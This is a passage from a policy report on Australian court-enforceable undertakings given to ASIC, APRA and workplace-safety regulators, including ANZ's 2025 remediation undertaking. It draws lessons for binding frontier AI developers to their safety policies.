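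ASIC treated the four major Australian banks differently. It sued ANZ, Westpac and National Australia Bank in 2016 and later sued Commonwealth Bank. ANZ and National Australia Bank gave undertakings in November 2017 as part of agreements to resolve their cases, and the judge published her decision. Commonwealth Bank gave an undertaking in July 2018, agreeing to pay A$15 million for the benefit of the community and A$5 million towards ASIC's costs, and to engage an independent reviewer (ASIC, 2018). The Federal Court of Australia also imposed a A$5 million penalty on the bank (*Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, 2018).

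The comparison supports Hayne's view that undertakings are weak when they replace a court case. Commonwealth Bank promised to pay more than five times as much as the three foreign banks combined, and it also faced a public judgment. But most of that money came through the undertaking and only a quarter was the penalty, so a court case alone would have cost the bank much less. ASIC appears to have obtained strong terms because it was already suing, although differences in the banks' conduct may explain some of the gap.

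### ASIC's reply

ASIC disputed Hayne's account of its record. According to Digital Finance Analytics, ASIC said it had litigated twice as often as it had accepted undertakings. Figures in the Senate committee's report make this plausible. Between July 2011 and December 2013, ASIC achieved 187 criminal and civil outcomes, compared with 95 undertakings and other negotiated outcomes, excluding the work of its small business team.

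But those 187 outcomes included cases against insider traders and company directors, so the ratio does not show how ASIC treated large banks. Hayne's counts for the major banks do show this, with undertakings outnumbering civil proceedings by 13 to 10. He also noted, in a passage quoted by The New Daily (2018), that 70 per cent of ASIC's enforcement outcomes came from the small business team, which mainly prosecuted directors who had failed to help liquidators.

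A better defence is that the law limited what ASIC could have achieved in court. Section 912A of the Corporations Act sets out the basic duties of licensed financial firms, and until March 2019 a court could not impose a penalty for breaching it. In *ASIC's approach to enforcement after the Royal Commission* (2019), Sean Hughes, then an ASIC commissioner, said that many of ASIC's undertakings had concerned breaches of this section. A court could have declared publicly that those firms had broken the law, but it could not have fined them. Hayne was right that undertakings brought little punishment, but in these cases that was partly Parliament's fault.

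The ANAO's audit found no evidence that ASIC treated promisors differently because of their size. ASIC welcomed this as confirmation that it did not favour large firms, according to *ASIC gets EU pass mark, with caveats* (Taylor, 2015). But the ANAO had examined cases in which ASIC had already accepted an undertaking, whereas the Senate committee suspected that ASIC was more likely to negotiate with a large company and to sue a small one. To test that suspicion, the auditors would have needed to compare similar misconduct by large and small firms, including the cases that went to court. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that ASIC was even-handed in handling undertakings than that it was even-handed in choosing when to use them.

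ASIC commissioned researchers at the University of New South Wales to study whether undertakings have a general deterrent effect, meaning that they deter firms other than the one that signs. For the pilot study, released in 2018, the researchers interviewed people at competing firms, whose answers suggested that an undertaking can influence other firms' conduct.

This is useful evidence, but it depends on firms' accounts of their own behaviour in a study their regulator had commissioned. Financial firms also have a reason to speak well of undertakings, since the alternative may be a court case. Hayne could accept that competitors take notice of undertakings and still argue that they would take more notice of a large fine. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare what competitors did after an undertaking with what they did after a court penalty for similar misconduct.

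An undertaking may also influence competitors by showing them what the regulator expects, whether or not they fear punishment. This could work well in frontier AI, where only about a dozen companies have safety policies and each would probably read a rival's undertaking closely. A precise promise about when to test a model could show the others what a regulator considers adequate.

### "Why not litigate?"

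ASIC never accepted that it had started by asking how to reach agreement, but it agreed that a regulator should not start that way. It also conceded that it should take large institutions to court more often. In October 2018, soon after the interim report, it adopted an approach it called "Why not litigate?"

Hughes explained that ASIC must first be satisfied that a contravention is more likely than not and that pursuing it would be in the public interest. It then asks why it should not go to court. He stressed that this did not mean litigating everything, because court cases are slow, expensive and unpredictable. ASIC also set up an Office of Enforcement to make these decisions consistently and to separate enforcement staff, as far as possible, from colleagues who deal with firms on other matters.

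In March 2019, Parliament attached civil penalties to section 912A and raised the maximum for a company to A$525 million. This gave ASIC far more to gain from going to court, whatever its enforcement culture.

Undertakings then became rare. ASIC's *Annual Report 2017–18* (2018) records 27 accepted in the year to June 2018, up from 16 the year before. By calendar year, ASIC's register lists 23 undertakings for 2017, 20 for 2018, two a year from 2019 to 2021 and one for 2022. ASIC accepted 18 of the 20 from 2018 before the interim report appeared. No major bank has given ASIC an undertaking since July 2018, although ANZ has since given one to APRA.

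The timing suggests that the royal commission caused much of the fall, though the new penalties may have contributed. The register cannot show how much each contributed, or whether misconduct became less common. The Parliament of Australia's *Enforcement outcomes and dispute resolution* reports that another Senate inquiry heard in 2024 that ASIC's commitment to tougher enforcement appeared to have "fallen by the wayside".

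### The 2021 guide

ASIC rewrote its guide to undertakings, Regulatory Guide 100, in November 2021, and several of the changes respond to the criticisms of 2014 and 2018. When an undertaking finally resolves a matter, ASIC now generally requires the promisor to admit that it contravened specific provisions, rather than only acknowledge that ASIC had concerns. The admissions must reflect how serious the conduct was.

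An admission may help customers or investors who sue the company, so a company that expects such claims has less reason to offer an undertaking that includes one. Admissions are also poorly suited to a promise meant to prevent harm, because a frontier developer that had broken no law would have nothing to admit.

The guide allows ASIC to combine an undertaking with a court case. ASIC might seek penalties in court over some customers' losses, for example, while the promisor undertakes to compensate a wider group. ASIC will generally consider an undertaking only after comparing it with other available remedies. If a promisor breaks a term and ASIC thinks further action is warranted, it will ordinarily apply to the court.

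Outsiders can also learn more about what happens after signing. ASIC says it will publish a summary of the reviewer's final report or a statement referring to its content, and will normally do the same for interim reports. This is less than publishing the reports in full. When ASIC officials discussed full publication with the Senate committee, they warned that it might discourage firms from giving undertakings at all.

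The rules on reviewers are now much more detailed. Before ASIC consents to a reviewer, it considers whether the candidate:

- audits the promisor;
- earned significant fees from the promisor in the previous two years;
- has staff with a financial interest in the promisor;
- took part in the promisor's strategic planning;
- designed or previously reviewed the systems under examination.

ASIC also looks at whether a reviewer who worked on an earlier undertaking went on to earn significant fees from that promisor within two years. This addresses the risk that a reviewer will write a lenient report in the hope of more work. A reviewer must tell ASIC about any conflict that arises during the job, and ASIC may require the promisor to end the engagement. ASIC amended the guide in April 2026 to align it with its updated guidance on conflicts of interest.

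None of these factors automatically disqualifies a candidate. ASIC promises only to scrutinise carefully any proposal to use the promisor's auditor, so it could still approve an appointment like the one at Commonwealth Financial Planning. That flexibility might be necessary in frontier AI, where suitable reviewers are scarce. ASIC also did not adopt the Senate committee's proposal to require an independent reviewer by default, and the guide requires one only for some undertakings.

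### Undertakings in 2025 and 2026

The number of undertakings has recovered slightly, to five in 2023 and six in each of the next two years. Of the six in 2025, three came from auditors and were announced in a single media release. Two others came from Macquarie Investment Management in September and Netwealth in December, so ASIC still accepts undertakings from large investment businesses. By late August 2026, the register listed none for that year.

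Court penalties grew much larger over the same period. In the year to June 2026 ASIC obtained a record A$830 million in civil penalties, as well as A$644 million in refunds for customers (Martin 2026, *ASIC posts record $830m in penalties in strongest enforcement year yet*). The register shows five undertakings for those twelve months, down from the 27 ASIC accepted in the year before the interim report.

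## Three banks under undertakings to fix their risk management

While ASIC was turning to the courts, APRA, the prudential regulator, accepted undertakings from three of Australia's four largest banks: Commonwealth Bank in 2018, Westpac in 2020 and ANZ in 2025. All three concerned non-financial risk, meaning the harm a bank can suffer or cause through failed processes, misconduct or breaches of the law, rather than bad loans. Each bank promised to find out why its controls kept failing and to fix them. These undertakings are the closest Australian parallel to a frontier safety policy because they cover how a company controls its own risks.

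APRA also required each bank to hold extra capital, called a capital add-on, until APRA was satisfied with the bank's risk management. Unlike a fine, an add-on stays with the bank, but the bank has to fund it from its shareholders or its profits, which costs more than borrowing. If the difference were five percentage points a year, an add-on of A$1 billion would cost a bank about A$50 million a year.

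### Commonwealth Bank

In May 2018 an inquiry set up by APRA reported that years of financial success had made Commonwealth Bank complacent about non-financial risk. The bank gave APRA an undertaking to carry out a remedial action plan, separate from the undertaking on benchmark rates that it gave ASIC two months later. The consultancy Promontory reported on the bank's progress as independent reviewer. APRA set the bank's capital add-on at A$1 billion. It removed half in November 2020 and the rest in September 2022, more than four years after the bank signed the undertaking.

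The improvements may have lasted. Kalkine's *From earnings to regulatory wins* (2026), an article for investors, reports that an independent review found sustained outcomes and continuing improvement from the plan. These findings came more than three years after the add-on ended, which makes them better evidence than a good result on the day the bank finished, when it still had A$500 million of capital at stake.

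### Westpac

APRA imposed two add-ons of A$500 million each on Westpac, in July and December 2019, before it investigated the bank in 2020. In December 2020 Westpac undertook to fix weaknesses in its culture, governance and accountability and to address their root causes. It set up a repair program and appointed an independent reviewer.

APRA removed the first A$500 million in July 2024 because Westpac had made progress. It kept the other half in place until the bank had finished the work and APRA had checked for itself whether the improvements would last. It removed that half in October 2025, almost five years after Westpac signed the undertaking. By then the bank had been holding extra capital for more than six years.

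APRA removed the add-on in two halves, which let it reward progress without giving up its leverage. In its announcement, it was still cautious about Westpac's achievements. APRA member Therese McCarthy Hockey warned that effective programs of this kind may keep uncovering old problems.

Five years may be reasonable for changing how tens of thousands of bank staff handle risk, but frontier safety policies have existed for little more than three years. If a developer took as long to fix its testing as Westpac took to fix its risk management, it would release many models before it finished.

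### ANZ's plan without an undertaking

ANZ tried to make similar repairs for almost six years before it gave an undertaking. After the Commonwealth Bank inquiry, it assessed itself against the inquiry's findings and in November 2018 gave APRA a report with ten key findings about its own culture, accountability and governance. In June 2019 it committed to APRA to address them. The next month APRA imposed an add-on of A$500 million, to last until ANZ had completed the work.

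According to the background recitals in ANZ's undertaking, an independent expert hired by the bank found in October 2021 that it had made significant progress, but that much of the work was unfinished and ANZ had to do more to make the changes last. In March 2022 a senior executive attested to APRA that the bank had completed most of the planned actions, but acknowledged that some were not yet part of its normal operations. APRA left the add-on in place.

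ANZ kept changing its repair programs over the next two years. The main one, I.AM Amplified, gave the whole bank a common framework and computer system for managing operational risk. In August 2024, problems with staff conduct and risk management emerged in its Global Markets business, which trades bonds and other financial products. APRA raised the add-on to A$750 million and required an independent review.

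The consultancy Oliver Wyman spent five months examining the culture and risk governance of Global Markets. In its report, as quoted in the undertaking, it described the behaviour that had prompted the review as "isolated incidents", called the overall culture positive and found no other significant risk events in the business. But it also identified five root causes of the shortcomings there, noted that earlier reviews had raised similar themes, and saw "a reasonable degree of likelihood" that some of these causes existed elsewhere in the bank.

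APRA (2025) relied on the second group of findings. It accepted that I.AM Amplified had made progress but concluded that finishing the program would not be enough, because a new framework and computer system would not change ANZ's habits. Staff still did not fully understand the bank's processes and risks, and its risk specialists did not challenge the business effectively. The bank preferred short-term fixes, treated problems in isolation and reacted to risks after they had arisen.

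ANZ was financially sound and had not yet had a serious prudential problem, but APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, said the regulator was not prepared to wait for one. He pointed to other large banks where similar weaknesses had caused material problems.

### What ANZ promised in 2025

ANZ signed its undertaking on 2 April 2025. The document sets out a process for deciding what the repairs should be, rather than listing them, and then binds ANZ to carry them out.

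Paragraph 16 required an independent reviewer, approved by APRA, to find out why the weaknesses had persisted across the whole bank and to compare the causes with the repairs already under way. The reviewer also had to give its opinion on how long the repairs should take. It had 90 days and could discuss its emerging findings directly with APRA. Business Recorder's *ANZ’s ‘good news’ culture masking problems, bank review finds* (2025) names the consultancy McKinsey as the reviewer.

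The review found six root causes, including a reluctance to challenge colleagues, weak risk management skills and inconsistent policies across the bank's divisions. Another was that ANZ tended to deliver projects in a "mechanical" way without lasting results, which may be why it completed most of its 2019 plan without satisfying APRA.

Under paragraph 17, ANZ then had 90 days to write a remediation plan. The plan had to define the outcomes ANZ was aiming for, called target states, and list the activities that would achieve them. It also needed a timetable that was "specific, measurable and achievable" and the names of the executives responsible for each part. ANZ had to commit funding for the life of the plan, consider APRA's feedback and get its own board's approval before asking for APRA's. According to ANZ's *Root Cause Analysis Summary* (2025), the bank submitted the plan on 30 September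 2025. APRA approved it on 7 November, and ANZ announced the approval later that month (ANZ, 2025).

Paragraph 18 is the most important for anyone hoping to make a safety policy binding. In it, ANZ promises to implement the approved plan in full and by its deadlines. That one sentence lets APRA ask a court to enforce a long document that the bank wrote for itself. ANZ made the promise seven months before APRA approved the plan, so it did not know exactly what it would have to do. But it controlled the drafting, and APRA could refuse to approve a weak draft.

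Paragraph 19 requires a reviewer to report on ANZ's progress every three months. The reports have no fixed end date. They must continue until the reviewer, rather than ANZ, concludes that the bank has completed the activities and achieved the target states, and that the improvements will last. ANZ's reviewer mainly checks whether the bank is keeping its promises, which few of the reviewers in the ANAO's audit had to do.

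When ANZ believes it has finished, paragraph 20 requires an attestation from the responsible executive, the chair of the board's risk committee "and/or" the chair of its audit committee, so a single signature may be enough. The attestation requires ANZ to have "substantially achieved" the target states, while the reviewer must find that it has achieved them. The bank could therefore sign while the reviewer was still reporting gaps.

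APRA raised ANZ's add-on to A$1 billion when it announced the undertaking. In paragraph 21 of the undertaking, ANZ agreed to apply for removal of all or part of the add-on only when it has reasonable grounds to conclude that it can satisfy APRA that it has complied with the undertaking, completed the planned activities and substantially achieved the target states.

The promise about executive pay, in paragraph 22, is weaker. ANZ must "consider and give significant weight to" progress on the plan when it sets bonuses and when it decides whether the people responsible are still suitable for their jobs. The paragraph does not specify any reduction in bonuses, so a board that considered progress carefully and then paid full bonuses would probably have kept the promise.

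ANZ did more than consider it. Promontory's *Independent Review of Australia and New Zealand Bank's Root Cause Remediation Plan* (2025) reports that delivery of the plan is now part of the executives' performance scorecards. Delivery also affects the bonus pool for all employees, so they all have a financial interest in the undertaking.

Australian law requires banks to identify senior people who are accountable for particular parts of the business and to record their duties in accountability statements. In paragraphs 23 and 24, ANZ promised to add its obligations under the undertaking to the relevant statements and to tell APRA who was accountable for meeting them. It has since updated the statements of every director and of the executives who run the bank. The chief executive is accountable for delivering the program on time and for dealing with APRA and the reviewer, and the chief risk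 officer must tell the board whether the program is working.

If the bank breaks any of these promises, APRA may go to the Federal Court under section 18A or use any of its other powers. The undertaking can be changed in writing with the approval of an APRA general manager, who is less senior than the chair who accepted it.

### Changing the undertaking and changing the plan

ANZ and APRA have varied the undertaking once so far, to change the reporting timetable in paragraph 19. The first progress report was originally to cover the three months after APRA approved the plan and was due in early March 2026. APRA's *Court Enforceable Undertaking Varied* instead required the reviewer to report, within 20 business days of the plan's approval, on how ANZ had set it up. The first progress report then covered the six months to the end of March 2026, with quarterly reports after that. APRA got an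 early assessment of the plan but waited almost two months longer for the first progress report. The variation did not change the rule about when the reports may stop.

ANZ has changed the plan itself more often. In the six months to March 2026 it widened the scope of some tasks, moved several deadlines, extended at least one and reassigned some responsibilities. It sorts changes into four tiers, and its board must approve those in the top two. Promontory found that the changes did not reduce the plan's overall scope or delay its completion, and ANZ made some of them at APRA's request. ANZ sends APRA the approved updates every quarter.

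Paragraph 18 requires APRA's agreement to new deadlines, but the undertaking has no similar rule for other changes to the plan after APRA has approved it. APRA might argue that ANZ must implement the approved version, and the A$1 billion add-on gives the bank good reason not to challenge that view. The same gap could be serious in an undertaking about AI safety, because a developer could raise a capability threshold in the attached policy without changing the undertaking itself.

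### What the reviewer found

ANZ chose Promontory to report on its progress. In its first report, in November 2025, Promontory concluded that the plan covered the root causes and gave ANZ a sound basis for fixing them. But it also noticed that some words describing the target states, such as "consistency" and "customer first", were open to interpretation. The plan had more than 140 measures of success, and several recorded whether ANZ had completed a process, not whether risk management had improved. Promontory advised the bank to use fewer measures and put more weight on results as the work went on.

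AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A developer can run every test in its safety policy on schedule and still release a model whose safeguards are easy to get around. A reviewer who only counted completed tests would report that the developer had fully complied.

When ANZ says an activity is finished, it submits a file of evidence for Promontory to check. Promontory may also ask for interviews, demonstrations or data to test. The standard rises as the work proceeds. Promontory checks that a design is a sound basis for reaching the target state, but by the final stage it looks for effects on the bank's risk culture, controls and business decisions.

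Promontory's *Independent Review of Australia and New Zealand Bank's Root Cause Remediation Plan* (2026), the first progress report, shows that little of this testing had happened a year after ANZ signed. Of the plan's 151 activities, 58 were designs. ANZ had submitted two designs, as scheduled, and Promontory had accepted one of them, a high-level structure for the bank's risk teams. ANZ aimed to complete most of the others by the end of September 2026.

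Promontory judged the program to be "on track", but ANZ's overall rating in the report was amber. ANZ rated staffing red because it could not hire risk specialists fast enough. Of the 32 groups of activities, it rated 15 green, 15 amber and two red. These ratings came from ANZ's own reporting, although Promontory also attended the monthly meetings of the program's oversight committee, which the chief executive chairs.

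Promontory found some problems on its own. ANZ had recorded about 223 cases in which one piece of work depended on another, more than half of them identified during those six months, but Promontory noticed others that should have been on the list. It also found that some measures of success were still "to be defined" and that ANZ had not yet clearly defined when the program would be done.

It also worried that the bank might put deadlines ahead of quality. Earlier attempts at change had suffered from what ANZ's own review called a "tick-box" culture. The undertaking could make this worse, because the plan's deadlines are binding and executives' bonuses depend partly on keeping the plan on track. Promontory is supposed to prevent this by refusing to accept work that meets a deadline but fails to achieve its purpose.

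Not everyone trusts Promontory to do so. Capital Brief's *ANZ’s compliance déjà vu* reports that ANZ hired the firm in 2022, after APRA found deficiencies in the bank's risk management, and that Promontory reported positively on the bank's progress during the bond trading scandal. Promontory had also reviewed I.AM Amplified, the program that APRA later judged insufficient. Retail Banker International's *ANZ penalised for regulatory breaches* reports that ANZ has engaged Promontory to assess a separate program, set up in response to ASIC's findings about its retail bank. Some work has since moved from that program into the APRA plan, so Promontory is paid for work on both.

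The earlier positive reports do not prove that Promontory was lenient, because a reviewer can correctly report that a bank is delivering its program even when the program is too narrow. APRA also accepted that I.AM Amplified was making progress, but objected that it addressed only part of the problem. Still, under ASIC's guide, recent fees from the promisor and earlier reviews of the same systems are reasons for close scrutiny. The undertaking let APRA reject ANZ's choice of reviewer, and APRA approved Promontory.

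The public reports have at least been frank about the program's weaknesses. ANZ (2026) released the first progress report, including its red ratings, the day after Promontory signed it. In August 2026 the bank's chief executive, Nuno Matos, told investors that ANZ was on track to deliver the activities in the plan. That claim is about completing activities, and ANZ could largely have made it about its 2019 plan in March 2022.

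### The add-on and the threat of court

The banks' results are limited evidence that undertakings succeed where voluntary plans fail. APRA decided that Commonwealth Bank and Westpac had finished their repairs, whereas ANZ's plan of 2019 fell short. But APRA made its decision about the first two banks after receiving reports from reviewers whom the banks paid, and it had designed the process and had reason to want it to work. A more independent test would compare customer losses, breaches of the law or serious control failures before and after the undertaking.

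One reason to want such a test is that many programs to improve risk management fail to show tangible results, according to *Risk remediation insights* (2026) by Rhizome, a consultancy that has worked with large and small organisations. Rhizome has an interest in selling better programs, but its complaint matches what APRA found at ANZ.

There is also no comparison group. The closest substitute is to compare ANZ before and after it signed, but many things changed at once in April 2025.

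| | ANZ from 2019 | ANZ from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who diagnosed the problem | ANZ, in a self-assessment | A reviewer approved by APRA |
| The plan | A commitment to APRA | Approved by the board and APRA, and legally binding |
| Outside review | An expert's report in October 2021, with further APRA reviews | Regular reports until the reviewer is satisfied |
| Attestation | Most actions complete | All activities complete and target states substantially achieved |
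| Capital add-on | A$500 million, then A$750 million from August 2024 | A$1 billion |
| Court orders for breach of the plan | Not available | Available |

If the new plan succeeds, any of these changes could be the reason. The bank also has a new chief executive and several new senior managers, who might have run a better program even without an undertaking.

An add-on of A$500 million to A$750 million was not enough to fix the weaknesses at ANZ, even alongside a detailed plan and an outside expert. APRA kept the add-on in place for more than five years while the bank worked on its own plan, and then still found the weaknesses across the bank. At Westpac, too, APRA imposed A$1 billion of add-ons and then sought an undertaking a year later.

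One possible reason is that add-ons are cheap for a large bank. At the assumed A$50 million a year, ANZ's current add-on would cost it less than three days' profit, based on the A$1.94 billion that Kalkine reports for the last quarter of 2025. Morningstar DBRS (2026), a credit rating agency, called the add-on's financial impact manageable when it confirmed ANZ's rating in September. It also said it could downgrade the bank if repeated risk management failures materially damaged its business or capital. A downgrade could cost ANZ much more than the add-on, because a lower rating makes borrowing more expensive.

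None of this shows that the threat of court made Westpac or Commonwealth Bank fix their risk management. Each had a capital add-on of A$1 billion for most of its undertaking, so we can't tell from either case what an undertaking would have achieved alone. APRA could also have imposed tougher measures if they had refused to cooperate. Martin (2026), in *APRA slaps ING with capital add-on over liquidity failures*, reports that APRA took such measures in September 2026 against ING's Australian bank, which had overstated its liquidity for years. It imposed licence conditions and an add-on of A$50 million. A bank negotiating an undertaking knows that APRA can impose such measures without its agreement.

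Court enforcement and the add-on probably suit different promises. A court can easily tell whether ANZ delivered a report within 90 days or gave its plan to the board, but it would struggle to decide whether the bank had achieved a "customer first" approach to risk. The add-on works better for that broader promise, because APRA can keep it in place until it is satisfied and does not have to prove a breach to anyone.

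Frontier developers do not have to hold capital against the risks of their models, so a regulator could not copy this arrangement in full. The regulator could still require a plan, a reviewer and an attestation. But if a developer met its deadlines without making its models safer, the regulator would need something else of value to withhold, or promises precise enough for a court to judge.

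## Undertakings in place of prosecution for workplace safety offences

APRA gave ANZ a reason to keep its promises by making it hold A$1 billion of extra capital, whereas Australia's workplace safety regulators use the threat of criminal prosecution. A company accused of a safety offence can offer an undertaking, and if the regulator accepts it, the prosecution stops or never begins.

Most of the rules come from the model Work Health and Safety Act, a 2011 template that the Commonwealth and every state and territory except Victoria have enacted with local changes. Queensland has the longest experience with safety undertakings, having received its first offers in 2003.

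### Doing more than the law requires

The banks' undertakings to APRA were mostly promises to fix their own faults. Safety regulators expect a company to do that anyway, and ask for more. SafeWork NSW, the regulator in New South Wales, accepts an undertaking only if it will benefit the company's workplace, its industry and the wider community. SafeWork SA, its South Australian counterpart, looks for the same benefits and wants them to go beyond legal compliance. It suggests, for example, counselling services for workers or safety guides that other firms in the industry can use.

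The Australian Capital Territory Work Health and Safety Commissioner's *Work Health and Safety (WHS Undertakings) Guidelines 2020 (No 1)* (2020) explain what counts as going beyond a company's existing legal duties. If a worker was injured by a machine without a guard, the company should not offer to fit the guard, because the law already required one. It can't give money to a charity to spend as it likes, because the community benefit has to improve safety. Where possible, each promise must have a cost and a deadline. The company must let the regulator use any intellectual property the company develops under the undertaking. If it advertises the undertaking's benefits, it must disclose that they resulted from an alleged contravention.

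These rules would suit frontier AI in some ways. A developer could promise to build better tests for dangerous capabilities and let the regulator share them with the developer's competitors. But the regulator would need to know what the developer already had to do, and the law requires little of most developers. The regulator could use the developer's published safety policy as the baseline, so that the developer got no credit for promising again to run a test the policy already described.

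Asking a company for extra safety measures can also encourage delay. *Understanding effective enforcement tools in work health and safety* (2018), a review by the Centre for Work Health and Safety, a New South Wales government research body, reports a concern raised in interviews that a company might postpone safety spending until its undertaking took effect, so that the spending would count. A frontier AI developer could likewise postpone safety research while it negotiated an undertaking.

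The regulator must give the company written reasons for accepting or rejecting its offer and publish its reasons for accepting. This helps outsiders judge whether the regulator was too lenient and lets other firms see what it expects. The company does not have to admit guilt, whereas ASIC has generally required admissions since 2021. Under the ACT guidelines, the undertaking should include a statement of regret and an acknowledgement that the regulator has alleged a contravention, and the company may not deny liability in it.

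### Breaking an undertaking is an offence

Breaching an undertaking is an offence under section 219 of the model Act. The Act originally set the maximum fine at A$50,000 for an individual and A$250,000 for a company. SafeWork NSW still gives A$250,000 as the maximum, but the current amount may be higher. The model Act set the same maximum for ignoring an improvement notice, an inspector's order to fix a problem. By August 2026, that fine had risen to A$389,700 for a company in New South Wales and A$414,000 under Commonwealth law, according to Safe Work Australia's *Jurisdictional Comparison Table* (2026).

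The court can also order the promisor to comply, or it can discharge the undertaking. It may make the promisor pay the regulator's legal costs and future monitoring costs.

While a promisor keeps its undertaking, the regulator cannot prosecute it for the incident. This protection becomes permanent once the promisor has done everything it promised, but ends if the promisor breaks the undertaking. The regulator can then prosecute the original offence as well. Prosecutors normally have two years to bring a safety case, but an undertaking could easily last longer, so the model Act gives them another six months from the breach or from when the regulator learns of it.

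The revived prosecution is the bigger threat. If convicted of the kind of offence that undertakings often resolve, a company in New South Wales faces a fine of up to A$2.33 million, about six times the maximum for ignoring an improvement notice. It would also have a criminal record, which many firms give undertakings to avoid.

A bank that breaks an undertaking to APRA faces court orders but no fine for the breach itself. An AI statute could fill this gap by copying section 219, so that a developer that skipped a promised test could be fined even if it made no money from this and nobody was hurt. The power to revive a prosecution would be harder to copy, because a developer that had lawfully weakened its safety policy would have committed no original offence to prosecute.

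### Reckless conduct and deaths

The model Act divides breaches of safety duties into three categories. A company commits a category 3 offence by failing in a duty. If the failure exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury, the offence is category 2. If the company was also reckless about that risk, the offence is category 1. Several jurisdictions now include gross negligence in category 1 as well. Regulators cannot accept an undertaking for a category 1 offence. New South Wales and South Australia also exclude industrial manslaughter, a separate offence for the worst conduct that causes a death.

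None of the three categories requires anyone to have been hurt. A company can commit a category 2 offence by leaving a high platform without a rail, even if nobody falls. This is a useful precedent for AI, where the aim is to act before a disaster. However, one regulator told Safe Work Australia's *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2026) that prosecuting risks that had not yet caused harm improved safety but that the evidence was difficult to gather.

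A fatal accident can be a category 2 offence because the categories depend on risk and recklessness. In most of the country, the law allows a regulator to settle such a case with an undertaking, though some regulators refuse as a matter of policy. Queensland law forbids this, according to OHSA, a workplace safety website.

Queensland introduced this ban in 2017, along with an offence of industrial manslaughter, after a review of the state's safety regulator. The government set up the review after two accidents in October 2016 killed six people, four on a ride at the Dreamworld theme park and two at a Brisbane racecourse.

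The main argument for the ban is that undertakings weaken accountability for deaths. A company that settles a case over a death with an undertaking avoids a conviction and admits nothing, and no court examines in public what went wrong. Relatives who wanted someone held responsible instead see the company pay for training courses and safety conferences. Undertakings can also seem to favour firms that can afford them.

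The argument against the ban is that it may reduce what a company spends on safety after a death. A fine goes to the government, and the company then has to meet only its ordinary legal duties. An undertaking usually costs the company much more, and some of the money goes towards preventing similar accidents elsewhere.

Other jurisdictions have not settled whether undertakings should be available for category 1, category 2 and industrial manslaughter offences. Safe Work Australia, the national body that maintains the model Act, received "mixed views" on this when it consulted on the Act in 2025. Its summary does not attribute these views to particular groups, but unions complained that regulators brought too few prosecutions and asked for a right to prosecute companies themselves. Some unions and representatives of bereaved families and injured workers also called the two-year time limit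 a major barrier to enforcement. People with these concerns have reason to be wary of any arrangement that replaces a trial.

### From accident to discharge

In 2021 a worker at a South Australian company fell 3.76 metres from a platform in a crushing plant onto a concrete floor and suffered serious head injuries. Jackway (2024) reported in *WHS Breach* that the company later agreed to spend more than A$875,000 on safety improvements under an undertaking.

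A company that wants an undertaking has to ask for one, although regulators often tell companies that the option exists. In New South Wales, the company first expresses interest. If the regulator decides that the incident and the company's record make an undertaking suitable, the company then submits a full proposal. Under the ACT guidelines, the investigation and any court case continue until the regulator accepts the offer, so the company gains little by prolonging the talks.

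SafeWork NSW then considers what the company has offered, whether it can afford it and what a court would probably do instead. It also considers the company's compliance history and how well it has supported the injured person, who can comment on the proposal. In the Commonwealth system, some circumstances count against an application, but Comcare's *Guide to Work Health and Safety Undertakings* still allows a company to apply if it explains why the regulator should consider an undertaking.

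Once SafeWork NSW accepts an undertaking, it assigns an inspector to verify the work. The company sends the inspector regular updates and evidence that it has finished each activity. In the ACT, the regulator may also require the company to set up a safety management system and hire outside auditors to check it. The company must give the regulator every audit report, with a letter certifying that it has not altered the report it received from the auditor, and must normally carry out the auditor's recommendations. A similar letter would be easy to add to any undertaking that relied on an independent reviewer.

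An undertaking ends when the promisor has fulfilled all its promises. In Queensland this typically took about three years, on top of negotiations that could last up to a year. *Submission to the 2018 Review of the model WHS laws* (Jess and Price, 2018) reported that some firms there did not know when the regulator would sign off their undertakings. The submission recommended that the regulator inspect the workplace at the end, meet the company and confirm that it had finished.

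An undertaking can also bind a company's directors. WorkSafe Queensland lists one that covers both Allegiant Solutions, a company accused of a category 2 offence, and its director, Kieren Chiverton. If the director of a frontier AI developer had personally promised that the company would run its safety tests, they might pay closer attention to whether it did.

### What firms and injured workers thought

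Johnstone and King (2008) studied Queensland's early undertakings by reading the documents and interviewing the regulator, companies that had applied, lawyers and private auditors. Between 2003 and February 2007, the regulator received 65 applications. It accepted 31 and rejected 21, and the applicants withdrew the other 13.

According to the Centre for Work Health and Safety's summary of their work, companies spent on average six to eight times the fine they could have expected in court. If the same ratio applied to the South Australian company's A$875,000, a court might have fined it about A$110,000 to A$145,000. This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from another state and a much earlier period, when the procedure was new.

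Companies were willing to pay more partly because an undertaking let them keep a clean criminal record and gave them some control over the outcome, which a trial would have left uncertain. Managers told Johnstone and King that undertakings made senior management more committed to safety and taught the business how to comply. Because an undertaking was legally binding, the managers responsible for it had the authority to change how colleagues worked. A safety team at a frontier developer might benefit in the same way, since it could tell executives who wanted an early release that skipping a test would be an offence.

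Johnstone and King also suggested involving unions and employers' associations in deciding whether to accept an offer, and consulting the workers affected by the contravention. The regulator and the company both have reasons to reach an agreement, and the people at risk may see weaknesses in it that neither wants to raise.

Gabrielle Jess interviewed the Queensland regulator, companies and injured people for a thesis completed in 2015. As Jess and Price summarise it, the companies thought their undertakings had improved safety. Some said that without an undertaking the same changes would have taken longer or might never have happened. But costs tended to exceed the original budgets, and in every case the company spent significantly more than it would have lost through prosecution. Staff changes at the regulator also frustrated companies, because a new official might disagree with advice they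 had already followed.

Companies also thought the process favoured medium and large businesses, which could spare staff to manage it for three years. Small firms were therefore less able to avoid a conviction. This would matter less for frontier developers, most of which are large, but it might matter if a regulator later used the process for smaller AI companies.

Only two of the people Jess interviewed had been injured. One was glad to have been asked for suggestions. The other did not understand the purpose of the undertaking and thought it was a conspiracy against him. In one case, the community benefit was lighting for social events, which the injured person found insulting after suffering a lifelong injury. Jess and Price warned that asking injured people for ideas could make them relive the accident, and might be meaningless if nobody told them whether the company had used their suggestions.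 They proposed mediated meetings between the company, the regulator and the injured person.

The Centre for Work Health and Safety interviewed people responsible for safety at 11 businesses in New South Wales, including some that had given undertakings. Interviewees considered undertakings particularly effective at improving safety practices and culture. Some firms that had been prosecuted said that little had changed, because the case had used up money set aside for safety. But one person whose company had given an undertaking thought a fine would have been a lighter penalty. Another company decided against an undertaking after its lawyers warned that preparing a proposal would cost more than the fine and that the regulator might reject it.

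All this evidence comes from small groups of people, many of whom had reasons to defend their decisions. A manager who has spent three years on an undertaking may not want to conclude that it was a waste of time. The Centre did not interview workers or unions, who might have noticed whether the changes affected work on the factory floor.

### Acceptances and missing outcomes

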